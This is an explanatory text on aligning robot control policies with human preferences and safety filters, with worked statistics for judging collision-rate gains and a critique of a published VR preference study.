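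Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on simulated robot and driving tasks. With labels computed from the true rewards and costs, PreSa earned more reward than other methods that used the same kinds of labels, and it was at least as safe as methods with access to the true costs. With labels from people in driving scenarios, it completed more of the task and drove safely more often than methods trained on preferences alone, which suggests the safety labels added information the preferences lacked. But PreSa's constraint applies to how the policy classifies recorded segments, so meeting the constraint doesn't cap the collision rate.

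### When preferences mix safety with taste

Many preference datasets contain only overall choices, which combine each person's view of safety with their personal taste. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied the case where people want different things but agree on what is dangerous.

If everyone dislikes danger enough, a pooled reward model will learn to penalize it. Suppose runs last 50 steps and personal taste adds or subtracts at most 0.1 points per step. Taste can then make the scores of two runs differ by at most 10 points. If an unsafe step subtracts more than 10 points, every person prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on enough of their choices will rank the runs the same way.

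However, a pooled model favours the majority's preferences, so if most labels come from people who like a slow robot, adding the learned reward to a task that needs speed will slow the robot down. Giving the learned reward less weight reduces the slowdown but also weakens the protection against danger.

Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their method infers each person's preferences from their labels and trains a policy that takes those preferences as an input. Different inputs produce different skills, such as driving slowly or turning left. A second policy then learns the new task by choosing one of these skills at each step. Since everyone avoids danger, every skill should avoid it too.

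The table gives averages over six simulated environments. A reward of 1 matches a method that knows the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 matches a policy trained on the task reward alone.

| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and learned reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
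| Task reward plus a reward from safety-only labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |

When one taste had ten times as many labels as the others, the skill method's averages changed by less than 0.02, while the weighted sum got worse by at least 0.1. Safety-only labels gave the best results, so developers who haven't yet collected labels should ask about safety separately.

A program generated these labels too, using one definition of danger for everyone. Real people may disagree about how close is too close. When Lin and Brown reversed some labels at random, violations increased but the task reward hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the task reward would miss the problem.

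### Teaching a limit by correcting the robot

People can also teach a robot a safety limit by nudging it while it moves. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, did this with robots that use *model predictive control* (MPC). At each step, such a robot uses a model of its own motion to find the best short plan within the limit, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The limit contains several unknown numbers, which the program learns from only the direction of each correction, such as "up" or "left", so people don't have to judge how far to push.

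The program starts with a wide range of possible values for these numbers. It assumes that people correct the robot while it is still safe, and that on average their corrections point towards a better balance of safety and progress. Each correction rules out the values that contradict it. With r unknown numbers, a correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining possibilities. Ten corrections therefore leave less than a thousandth of the possibilities when r is 2, but may leave 35% when r is 10. If the final estimate is at the edge of the original range, the program reports that the right values probably lie outside it.

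Fifteen people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of attempts at each task, with about 16 corrections per success. They also taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving, and succeeded in 84% of attempts with about seven corrections. A pouring attempt counted as a success if more than 50 g of water went into the sink, which measures safety only indirectly.

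Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. Each correction permanently removes some possible limits, so one mistaken "up" can rule out the correct one. The learned limit also covered only the places where people had corrected the robot. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so it learned where the top edge was but almost nothing about the bottom. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if its target is below the gate.

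### A filter that leaves the policy unchanged

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, a more flexible filter than VLN-SAFE's collision guard. It works with VLAs that control robot arms.

AEGIS models the gripper as one ellipsoid and the obstacle as another. If h is the gap between them, the gripper is safe as long as h stays at or above zero. The filter enforces a *barrier condition*:

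rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The closer the gripper gets to an obstacle, the more slowly it may approach. Hu and colleagues set α to 10 per second, so the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s at a gap of 10 cm, up to 10 cm/s at 1 cm, and not at all at zero. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the policy's choice, so it leaves safe actions unchanged. If the policy commands 20 cm/s straight towards an obstacle 1 cm away, the filter halves that speed.

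The value of α has to suit the control rate. AEGIS checks actions 20 times a second, so each action can close at most half of the remaining gap to the obstacle. At five actions a second, the rate in *EnQuery*, the same α would let the gripper move twice the gap, and it could hit the obstacle before the next check.

The filter also depends on perception. A vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to get in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its surface. AEGIS discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as possible errors, isolates the main cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. If the model identifies the wrong object, the filter does not account for the real obstacle. Discarding points can also make the obstacle look smaller than it is, for example by cutting off a jug's handle.

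Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on the π0.5 model in 1,600 simulated scenes, with an obstacle either near the target or directly in the way.

| Policy | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no rotation | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, no rotation | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, full movement | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, full movement | 68.9% | 67.5% |

This improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The filter also helped the arm finish its tasks, partly because the unfiltered arm sometimes knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target. But collisions still occurred in 22% of AEGIS runs without rotation and 31% of those with full movement. Hu and colleagues blame these mainly on perception errors, and also on contact by parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

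Filtering can also push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusually high ones, where it may behave erratically. This may explain why the completion rate on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with full movement.

### What each method guarantees

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between formal proofs, statistical bounds on failure, and test results. A proof gives the strongest assurance, but only while its assumptions hold.

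| Method | What the proof covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| PbCRL | Training reaches a locally best policy that meets the learned limit on average | Training is stable; the learned cost must also match the real danger for this to mean safety |
| Combined skills | Any combination of skills avoids unsafe actions | People agree on what is unsafe, labels are unlimited and every skill is optimal |
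| Safe MPC Alignment | The robot learns an acceptable limit within a calculable number of corrections | Corrections are right on average and the original range includes the right limit |
| AEGIS | The gripper never touches the obstacle | The filter has the right obstacle, both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects and the gripper starts clear |

PbCRL limits only an average, so some runs can have many collisions if others have few. The proofs for combined skills and AEGIS rule out all violations, but both methods still had some in tests, where their assumptions didn't fully hold. PreSa's classification target gives no comparable guarantee about collisions.

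Kim and colleagues also warn that evidence about one layer of a robot's software doesn't apply to another. A policy trained under a constraint may still need a filter, and developers have to test the two together.

### Combining a filter with preferences

The simplest combination uses preferences to shape the robot's style and a filter to prevent collisions. For example, the robot can learn from people's labels to wait at a doorway, while the filter checks every action before the robot carries it out.

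Developers should run the filter while recording the trajectories that people will compare. Otherwise, people judge movements that the filter will later change, and the policy isn't trained on the states the filter pushes it into. Hu and colleagues recommend adding training data from such states.

However, a policy trained with the filter on may come to rely on it, because dangerous actions no longer lead to collisions. Developers can discourage this by using a Lagrange multiplier to limit how often the filter intervenes on average. They should also record the policy's proposed action and the filter's replacement, which can form preference pairs like those from human takeovers. However, the filter makes only the smallest change that meets the barrier condition, and people may prefer a different one.

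Preferences can also set the filter's margin. If d is the distance to a person in metres, h = d − 0.3 sets a margin of 30 cm. Someone who wants more space could raise the 0.3 to 0.8, but the developers should fix a minimum that no preference can lower. The filter can't guarantee the margin if a person walks towards the robot faster than it can back away. A wide margin may also prevent the robot from passing anyone in a narrow corridor, so it would wait until it timed out unless the developers allowed a smaller margin there.

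## Choosing the comparators and the number of runs

Suppose developers align a robot's control policy with people's preferences, add a safety filter, and then record fewer collisions. The whole drop could be due to the filter, the extra training, or luck. To find out, the developers need suitable *comparators* (the policies they test the aligned one against) and enough runs to tell a real difference from chance.

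### What each comparator rules out

A good comparator shares as much as possible with the aligned policy and lacks one ingredient.

| Comparator | If the aligned policy does better, the gain didn't come only from |
|---|---|
| Frozen base policy | Chance |
| Base policy trained for equally long without preferences | Extra training |
| Base policy fine-tuned on recorded trajectories from the same scenes | Practice on those scenes |
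| Policy that imitates only the preferred trajectories | Good examples |
| Policy trained the same way on shuffled labels | The training procedure |
| Policy trained on a handwritten safety reward | A rule an engineer could have written |
| Base policy with a safety filter | Blocking dangerous actions |

A frozen policy that chooses its actions partly at random can appear to improve when it is rerun on tasks it failed. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a small network that briefly takes over when a simulated robot arm stalls. On a hammering task, the arm succeeded with the network's help in 63.5% of the runs that the base policy had failed. But when they reran the base policy alone from the same starts, it succeeded in 43.2% of them because of this randomness. Crediting the network with every rescued run would have greatly exaggerated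 its effect. Over all runs of that task, success rose by 13.5 percentage points, and the researchers detected no gain on three other tasks.

The amount of data can also explain a gain. In *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms on 5,000 recordings chosen for their relevance to the task. Success was 4.29 points higher than with the full pool of 40,000, but it was also 3.69 points higher with 5,000 recordings picked largely at random. Choosing relevant recordings therefore accounted for only 0.6 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

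For preference training, the matching comparator learns from the same trajectories without the preference labels. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) includes two versions. Both imitate expert demonstrations, but one also imitates all the base policy's runs, and the other only the successful ones. If the second does as well as the aligned policy, developers could have discarded the failures and skipped preference training.

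In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), the method followed the requested preference in 83.8% of simulated runs, compared with 59.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. As another comparator, the researchers trained the same starting policy on the same demonstrations without preference labels. It followed preferences much less well, so the labels mattered. But for preferences about clearance, the policy also completed its task less often than after ordinary fine-tuning.

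Shuffled labels test whether the content of the labels matters, but they make a poor baseline for measuring the size of a gain. In the connector tasks of Tang and colleagues, shuffling the labels made the robot perform worse than the base policy, so a comparison with the shuffled version alone would put the method's gain at 27 points instead of 21.5.

A handwritten reward is a fair comparator only if both policies get similar tuning and use the same learning algorithm. The choice of algorithm made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' crowd simulation. Simple rules can also be hard to beat. Sheng and colleagues replaced their trained network with a script that moved the arm back to an earlier position. Success rose by 14.9 points with the script and 13.5 with the network, and they detected no difference between the two.

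Developers can separate the effect of a filter from the effect of alignment by testing the base policy and the aligned policy, each with and without the filter. If the filter brings both policies to the same collision rate, developers need gains in comfort or efficiency to justify alignment.

### VL-DPO: a gain that came mostly from imitation

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with imitation on the same driving task, and also tested the two together. They started with MotionLM, a model trained on recorded driving to predict traffic. For each scene, it generated 12 five-second plans for the car. A vision-language model picked the best plan, and pairing it with each of the others gave 11 preference pairs.

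They graded the results with the Rater Feedback Score from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of rare and difficult driving situations. Trained raters scored three possible trajectories for each situation. Each trajectory started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when several faults occurred together.

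A program then compares the policy's plan with the three rated trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds. At 3 seconds and normal road speeds, a plan within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways of a rated trajectory gets that trajectory's full score. Outside this zone, the score falls tenfold for each further multiple of the limit:

score = rater's score × 0.1^(distance / limit − 1)

Suppose that at 3 seconds the plan is 6 m ahead of a trajectory that raters gave 10 points. The distance is 1.5 times the limit, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. The program takes the best match among the three trajectories and averages the results at 3 and 5 seconds. If the plan is back within the limits at 5 seconds, when they are wider, it gets (3.2 + 10) / 2 = 6.6. No plan can get less than 4.

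| Training | Score | Average over all 12 plans | Distance from top-rated trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned MotionLM) | 7.29 | 7.08 | 3.11 m |
| DPO alone | 7.44 | 7.37 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation alone | 7.84 | 7.86 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO, human preferences | 8.01 | 7.98 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO, model's choices | 8.16 | 8.07 | 2.88 m |

Training the model to imitate the trajectory that human raters scored highest raised its score by 0.55 points, and adding DPO raised it by another 0.32. DPO alone raised the score by 0.15 and moved the plans further from the top-rated trajectory. Comparing only the model with neither step and the model with both could have led readers to credit preference optimization with the full gain of 0.87 points (12%), although imitation alone achieved 63% of it.

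These results support using DPO as an addition to imitation rather than a replacement for it. They don't show how much the model's choices mattered, because there was no version with shuffled labels. The plans it picked scored 7.30 on average, while random picks would have averaged 7.08, so its labels were only slightly informative. The pairs made from human preferences led to a lower score, but there were at most three per scene instead of 11, which may explain the difference.

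The evaluation used 479 scenes, without confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so a gain as small as 0.15 may be due to chance. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. A safety fault could lower a trajectory's score by as little as 2 points, and because scores can't fall below 4, they don't show how bad the worst plans are.

### An interval for a collision rate

A collision rate measured in a test estimates the policy's true rate, which is the rate it would have over unlimited runs. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated from the test results, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

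Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The base policy in *EnQuery* had six collisions in 100 runs, so p is 0.06:

(0.0792 ± 0.0504) / 1.0384 = 0.028 and 0.125

Small tests give much wider ranges than this 2.8% to 12.5%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for ten trials, and when none of the ten has an event, the range is 0% to 28%. Ten was also the most common number of real trials per condition in the robot-hand papers that Abuelsamen surveyed.

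A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when a policy has no collisions, because it gives a range of zero width. In that case, developers can calculate an upper bound directly. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of 100 runs without a collision is (1 − p)^100. The bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

If a policy has no collisions in 100 runs, its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, an upper limit estimated by dividing 3 by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a collision, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. For 100 runs without a collision, the upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 3.7%, mainly because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error above the range instead of 5%.

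### How many runs a fall in collisions needs

Before testing, developers should decide how small an improvement they want to be able to detect. They also need to choose the *significance level*, which is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real one. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. For true collision rates p₁ and p₂,

runs per policy = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

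Here 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.842 to 80% power. For a fall from 6% to 4%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 = 1,860

That means 3,720 runs for two policies, or 62 hours on a real robot if each run takes a minute, including the reset. Each additional comparator adds 31 hours. It makes sense to test all the comparators in simulation and only the most informative ones on the real robot.

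With 100 runs per policy, the same improvement would reach significance only about one time in ten. About three times in ten, the safer policy would have at least as many collisions as the other one.

Testing in harder scenes can require fewer runs. If the base policy collides in 20% of head-on encounters and alignment also cuts that by a third, detecting the reduction takes about 490 runs per policy instead of 1,860. The result then applies only to head-on encounters, so developers still need to test ordinary scenes to check that collisions haven't risen elsewhere.

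### Pairing the scenes

Developers can also use fewer runs if they test both policies in the same scenes, for example the same 500. Some scenes are hard for any policy, and pairing keeps differences in scene difficulty from obscuring differences between the policies.

| | Aligned policy collides | Aligned policy doesn't collide |
|---|---|---|
| **Base policy collides** | 16 | 14 |
| **Base policy doesn't collide** | 4 | 466 |

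The base policy has 30 collisions (6%) and the aligned policy has 20 (4%). *McNemar's test* uses only the 18 scenes in which the outcomes differ. If the policies were equally safe, each of those scenes would be as likely to favour one policy as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 in either direction:

2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2^18 = 0.031

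The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four heads in 18 tosses. The p-value of 0.031 is below 0.05, so the difference is significant. If the developers had ignored the pairing and compared 30 collisions with 20, the p-value would have been about 0.15.

The number of scenes needed is roughly

7.85 × (share of scenes with different outcomes) / (difference in rates)²

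In this example, the number of scenes needed is 7.85 × 0.036 / 0.0004, or about 700 instead of 1,860. If the two policies' collisions were unrelated, the outcomes would differ in about 9.5% of scenes, and pairing would not reduce the number of scenes needed. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference in success takes 57 pairs, assuming the outcomes differ in 30% of them.

*CauSyncVLA* (2026) tested two parts of its robot controller by running the robot with and without each part from the same 500 starts. With the first part switched on, the robot succeeded from 80 starts where it had failed without it, and failed from 14 where it had succeeded. The p-value is about two in a trillion. For the second part, those counts were 24 and 17. Success rose by 1.4 percentage points, but with a p-value of 0.35, the rise could easily be due to chance.

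Pairing works less well when a policy acts partly at random. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, three runs of the unchanged policy from the same start gave different results in 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. Running each scene three times helps, but it doesn't triple the evidence, because a hard scene is hard every time. Sheng and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenes, with all their repeats. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns of a similar problem with robots that do several jobs in a row, since each job starts from the state the last one left.

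Test runs should also alternate between policies. Sheng and colleagues repeated one test of their base policy 11 times with the same code and scenes, and its success rate varied by 14.5 points, more than chance would usually produce. On a real robot, running the policies in random order in each scene spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention roughly evenly across them, according to *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026).

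### Repeated runs and repeated training

Thousands of runs can measure one trained policy's performance precisely, but they don't show whether the training method would work again. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same method can produce both good and bad policies.

Sangwan and Zhang (2026), in *Same Label, Different Interface*, trained ten policies for each setup in simulated assembly tasks. With one setup for threading a nut, six of the ten reached at least 50% success. They tested each policy in 128 simulated environments but counted those runs as one data point about the setup. In Li and colleagues' study of human recordings, the estimate of one effect was −18 points with one random seed and +1 with another.

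Suppose an alignment method produces policies whose true collision rates average 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,860 runs of one policy, the error from the limited number of runs is about 0.45 points, but the policy may differ from the method's average by 2 points or more. The combined error is √(2² + 0.45²), or about 2.05 points. Splitting the same 1,860 runs among five separately trained policies reduces the error to √(2²/5 + 0.45²), or about 1.0 point.

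If the base policy is an existing model, developers can keep it fixed and repeat only the alignment, ideally with new labels each time. They can skip the repeats if they only want to know whether one particular policy is ready for use, but they should then test that exact policy, and their results don't support a claim about the alignment method.

### Testing many measures

A paper might report collisions, near-collisions, clearance, timeouts, path length and jerk in several kinds of scene. If alignment changes nothing and developers run 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

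The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with five tests at the 0.05 level, each p-value has to be below 0.01. The *Holm correction*, which *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses to compare robot policies, gives the same protection against false positives and can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, only the first is significant under Bonferroni. The second is also significant under Holm, because 0.011 is below 0.0125, but the procedure stops at the third, because 0.020 is above 0.0167.

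Developers can avoid much of this problem by naming one main measure before the test. They also need new scenes for the final test if they used earlier results to choose among methods or saved versions of a policy. Sheng and colleagues measured an average gain of 6.9 points while developing their system, but 3.9 points when they repeated the test in new scenes with the same settings.

### Stopping a test early

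Running 50 trials and then adding more if the result isn't yet significant makes a false positive more likely, because each test of the accumulating data can produce one. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false positive is about 14%.

A *sequential test* allows for these looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, introduced one called STEP for outcomes with two values, such as success and failure:

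1. Developers choose the largest number of runs they can afford per policy, such as 500, and the chance of error they accept, such as 5%.
2. Before testing starts, a program divides that 5% equally among the 500 steps, so each step adds 0.01%. It then works out which pairs of success counts are uneven enough to justify stopping at each step.
3. After each run of both policies, the developers check the counts, and either stop or continue. If they reach 500 without a decision, the test is inconclusive.

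In a real towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and the other in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 runs per policy, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. Detecting small differences still takes many runs. In another real task, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, and STEP reached no decision. The researchers estimate that confirming a difference of that size would take a maximum of about 500 runs per policy.

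In one of the simulated tasks used to evaluate STEP, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of runs, so the task resembles a test for rare collisions. STEP needed 225 runs per policy, compared with 329 and 417 for two earlier sequential tests. The reported reduction of up to 32% is relative to such tests. STEP used 55% fewer runs than a fixed plan of 500.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to any score with a fixed minimum and maximum. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each run of both policies, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, it updates the total:

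new total = old total × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − base policy's score)]

The program adjusts ξ, a number between 0 and 1, using earlier runs only. Suppose ξ stays at 0.5, and the new policy always scores 0.8 while the baseline scores 0.4. Each run then multiplies the total by 1.2. The test stops when the total reaches 1 divided by the accepted error. For an accepted error of 5%, that threshold is 20, which takes 17 runs to reach. If the new policy is no better than the baseline, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

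The researchers applied N-SCORE to recorded tests of two policies on ten household and workshop tasks, half in simulation and half on a real robot. The table gives total runs for both policies. Partial credit is a score for how many steps of the task the robot completed.

| Test | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
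| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

In simulation, N-SCORE used 70% fewer runs than the fixed number and 53% fewer than STEP. On the real robot, it used 43% and 24% fewer, respectively. Most of the advantage over STEP came from scoring partial credit. An older sequential test with the same partial credit needed only 604 simulated and 260 real runs. When N-SCORE and STEP both used only success or failure, N-SCORE needed slightly more runs. The savings over a fixed number also depend on how large that number was.

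Both tests assume that runs are independent, so developers should draw new scenes at random instead of cycling through a small set.

### Why clearance needs fewer runs

Every run gives a clearance figure, whereas 94 of 100 runs may contain no collision. If clearance varies between runs with a standard deviation s, and developers want to detect a change of d in the average,

runs per policy = 2 × 7.85 × s² / d²

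Detecting a 0.2 m change in clearance, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, takes 2 × 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 63 runs per policy. Detecting a fall in the collision rate from 6% to 4% takes almost 30 times as many. N-SCORE can further reduce the number of runs needed to compare clearance if developers cap it at, say, 3 m and rescale it to between 0 and 1.

A rise in average clearance doesn't show that collisions have fallen. The average mostly reflects ordinary passes, while collisions happen in the few runs where something goes wrong. A policy may give people more room when its sensors detect them and still hit people the sensors miss. In Soualhi and colleagues' simulated corridor, clearance and collisions rose together.

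Developers can use near-collisions as an intermediate measure, but they would first have to show that policies with fewer near-collisions also have fewer collisions for their own robot and scenes.

A test with enough runs to compare clearance may have too few to compare collisions, which can make alignment look safer than it is. If both policies have six collisions in 100 runs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 6.6 percentage points to an equal rise. It would be true to report "no significant increase in collisions", but the aligned policy could still collide twice as often as the baseline. Sheng and colleagues call two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within a margin fixed in advance, in their case 5 points. That margin would be far too wide for collisions with people, and a narrower one requires many more runs.

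## Two published comparisons worked through

Two studies of mobile robots collected preferences from people, tested aligned policies against unaligned ones, and published enough numbers for a reader to redo the arithmetic. In the first, alignment changed collisions and clearance very little. In the second, the changes were large, but it is hard to tell how much the preferences contributed.

### The same pairs in three views

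In the virtual-reality (VR) study, which de Heuvel and colleagues presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2025, people judged how a simulated wheeled robot drove past someone standing among boxes. The four varied policies from *EnQuery* produced the 500 pairs of paths. The researchers recruited 32 people but lost one person's data to a technical fault. The other 31, whose average age was 24.6, each judged 25 of the pairs three times, once in each view, for a total of 2,325 comparisons.

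In VR, participants wore a headset and stood where the simulated person stood. The first-person video showed the scene from the same spot, through a camera that turned to follow the robot. The top-down video showed the whole path, with a wooden mannequin representing the person. Each participant saw the views in random order. The two paths played one after the other, without replays, and participants had to choose one even if they had no preference. Nothing marked the goal, so while the first path played they couldn't be sure whether a curve was a detour.

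About 81% of participants ranked the VR headset as the most useful view, and 91% ranked it as the one they would most like to use. Those percentages fit 26 and 29 people out of 32, so they seem to include the participant whose data the researchers removed. Participants also felt more confident about their choices in VR than with either video. The study can't show whether their choices were also more consistent in VR, because nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view.

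### What 68% agreement can mean

Participants made the same choice in VR and the top-down video for 69.2% of pairs, in VR and the first-person video for 68.6%, and in the two videos for 67.0%. De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the view and advise developers to collect all their labels in one view.

The advice is sensible, but the agreement figures alone don't establish the reason for it. Suppose a person has a fixed favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p, whatever the view. Two of their judgements match if both are right or both are wrong:

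chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Somebody who misjudges one pair in five would therefore produce the observed agreement even if the view made no difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the favourite 80% of the time corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4. A gap that small would not be surprising, since the researchers had already removed the paths with collisions or loops, so people were choosing between two acceptable ones.

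The spread between participants is also partly noise. If everyone had the same 69% chance of agreeing with themselves, individual results over 25 pairs would still vary with a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. The published standard deviation for VR and the top-down video is 9.6, so there is little sign that people differed. For the two videos it is 14.2, which suggests that switching between them affected some people more than others.

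One better hint of a real effect is that when participants chose differently in VR and in a video, the path they preferred in the video tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes ran closer to the person. Random mistakes wouldn't lean in one direction. But each participant had only about eight such disagreements for each combination of views, and the researchers ran no significance tests on them because they hadn't controlled how the two paths in a pair differed.

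Repeating five or so pairs within each view would have shown, with little extra work, whether the view affected people's choices. If people agreed with themselves 90% of the time in the same view and 68% across views, the view would explain the difference. If both figures were 68%, the disagreement would be noise.

### Three aligned policies and one without preferences

De Heuvel and colleagues fitted one reward model to the 775 choices from each view, then trained one policy on each model, mixing the learned score with the task reward at λ = 0.2. They trained a fourth policy on the task reward alone and ran all four 1,000 times in random scenes.

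The preferences had enough weight to matter. The learned score lies between −1 and 1 at every step, and a typical run lasts about 50 steps, so the weighted learned reward of two such runs can differ by up to 0.2 × 2 × 50 = 20 points, ignoring discounting. Reaching the goal is worth about 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. If the policies hardly changed, too small a weight is not the obvious explanation.

| | VR labels | Top-down labels | First-person labels | No preferences |
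|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collided | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Arrived | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Timed out | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Closest approach to the person | 1.33 m | 1.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Path length | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m |
| Travel time | 9.6 s | 9.7 s | 11.0 s | 9.8 s |
| Total turning | 3.2 rad | 3.1 rad | 4.1 rad | 2.8 rad |

Start with the collisions. The standard error of the difference between two of these rates is

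√(0.058 × 0.942 / 1,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 1,000) = 0.010

or about one percentage point. The largest gap from the unaligned policy is 0.6 points, and the largest gap between any two policies is 0.9, so every difference is smaller than its own standard error. For the policy trained on VR labels, the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points fewer collisions than the unaligned policy to 2.6 points more. The lower end would be a useful improvement and the upper end would mean half as many collisions again.

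The first-person policy had three fewer collisions than the unaligned one in 1,000 runs. If that 0.3-point difference were real, detecting it reliably would take about 84,000 runs per policy.

Clearance is harder to judge because the paper gives averages without a measure of spread. The gap between 1.33 m and 1.25 m would be statistically significant if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.9 m, which seems likely when the average is only 1.25 m. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, for example, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 cm, less than a third of the 8 cm gap. So the VR policy probably keeps slightly more distance than the unaligned one. By the same calculation, the top-down policy probably keeps slightly less.

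It is unclear whether anybody would notice 8 cm. In Jafari and colleagues' hallway experiment, which used a different robot in a different situation, comfort levelled off beyond about half a metre. An average can't show whether alignment reduced the already small number of passes closer than half a metre.

### What the authors conclude

De Heuvel and colleagues write that the aligned policies improve human-aware navigation, that the VR policy best balances efficiency and safety, and that the unaligned policy is less cautious. Their table does not clearly support these claims. The unaligned policy had fewer collisions than two of the three aligned ones, and it kept further from the person than the top-down policy did. The VR policy's advantage over the unaligned policy was 8 cm and a fifth of a second, but it had six more collisions in 1,000 runs, a difference that could be due to chance.

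The paper also calls the aligned paths smoother, based on paths drawn for four scenes. In the table, however, the unaligned policy turned the least. Total turning isn't the same as smoothness, since a robot can take a long gentle curve or a short jerky one, but the paper doesn't report jerk for the four policies.

The policy trained on first-person labels shows the clearest change. Its paths were 10% longer and took 12% more time, with nearly 50% more turning. De Heuvel and colleagues describe it as prioritizing safety, citing its 4.9% collision rate. The longer paths are probably a real property of the policy, but 1,000 runs are not enough to confirm the safety claim.

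The paper reports one training run per condition, so these results apply only to four particular networks. Five runs per view, and five more without preferences, would show whether the views lead to different behaviour. Retraining the unaligned policy a few times would be a good first step, because if its clearance ranged from 1.20 to 1.33 m across runs, that variation would be enough to explain the reported differences.

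De Heuvel (2026) writes in the doctoral dissertation *Learning Personalized and Human-Aware Robot Navigation* that the study found the view affected user experience, preference consistency and policy alignment. The questionnaires support the effect on user experience well. Establishing the effect on preference consistency requires repeated pairs, and establishing the effect on policy alignment requires repeated trainings.

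In *EnQuery*, labels that always favoured distance moved the robot at least 90 cm further from the person, whereas people's choices here moved it by 8 cm at most. People may not have wanted the robot to stay that far away. Perhaps some did while others wanted it to hurry, and pooling 31 people's labels cancelled out these preferences. Or the reward model may have learned little from noisy choices. The paper doesn't report its reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

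### *CHOP*: judging paths the robot didn't take

*CHOP* collects human preferences between alternative paths for a robot instead of between completed runs. Seneviratne and colleagues took camera images from SCAND, a public collection of recordings in which people steer robots around pedestrians. On each image they drew the robot's actual path and several *counterfactual* paths that it could have followed from the same position. Annotators compared the paths two at a time, considering how likely each was to lead to a collision and how efficient it looked.

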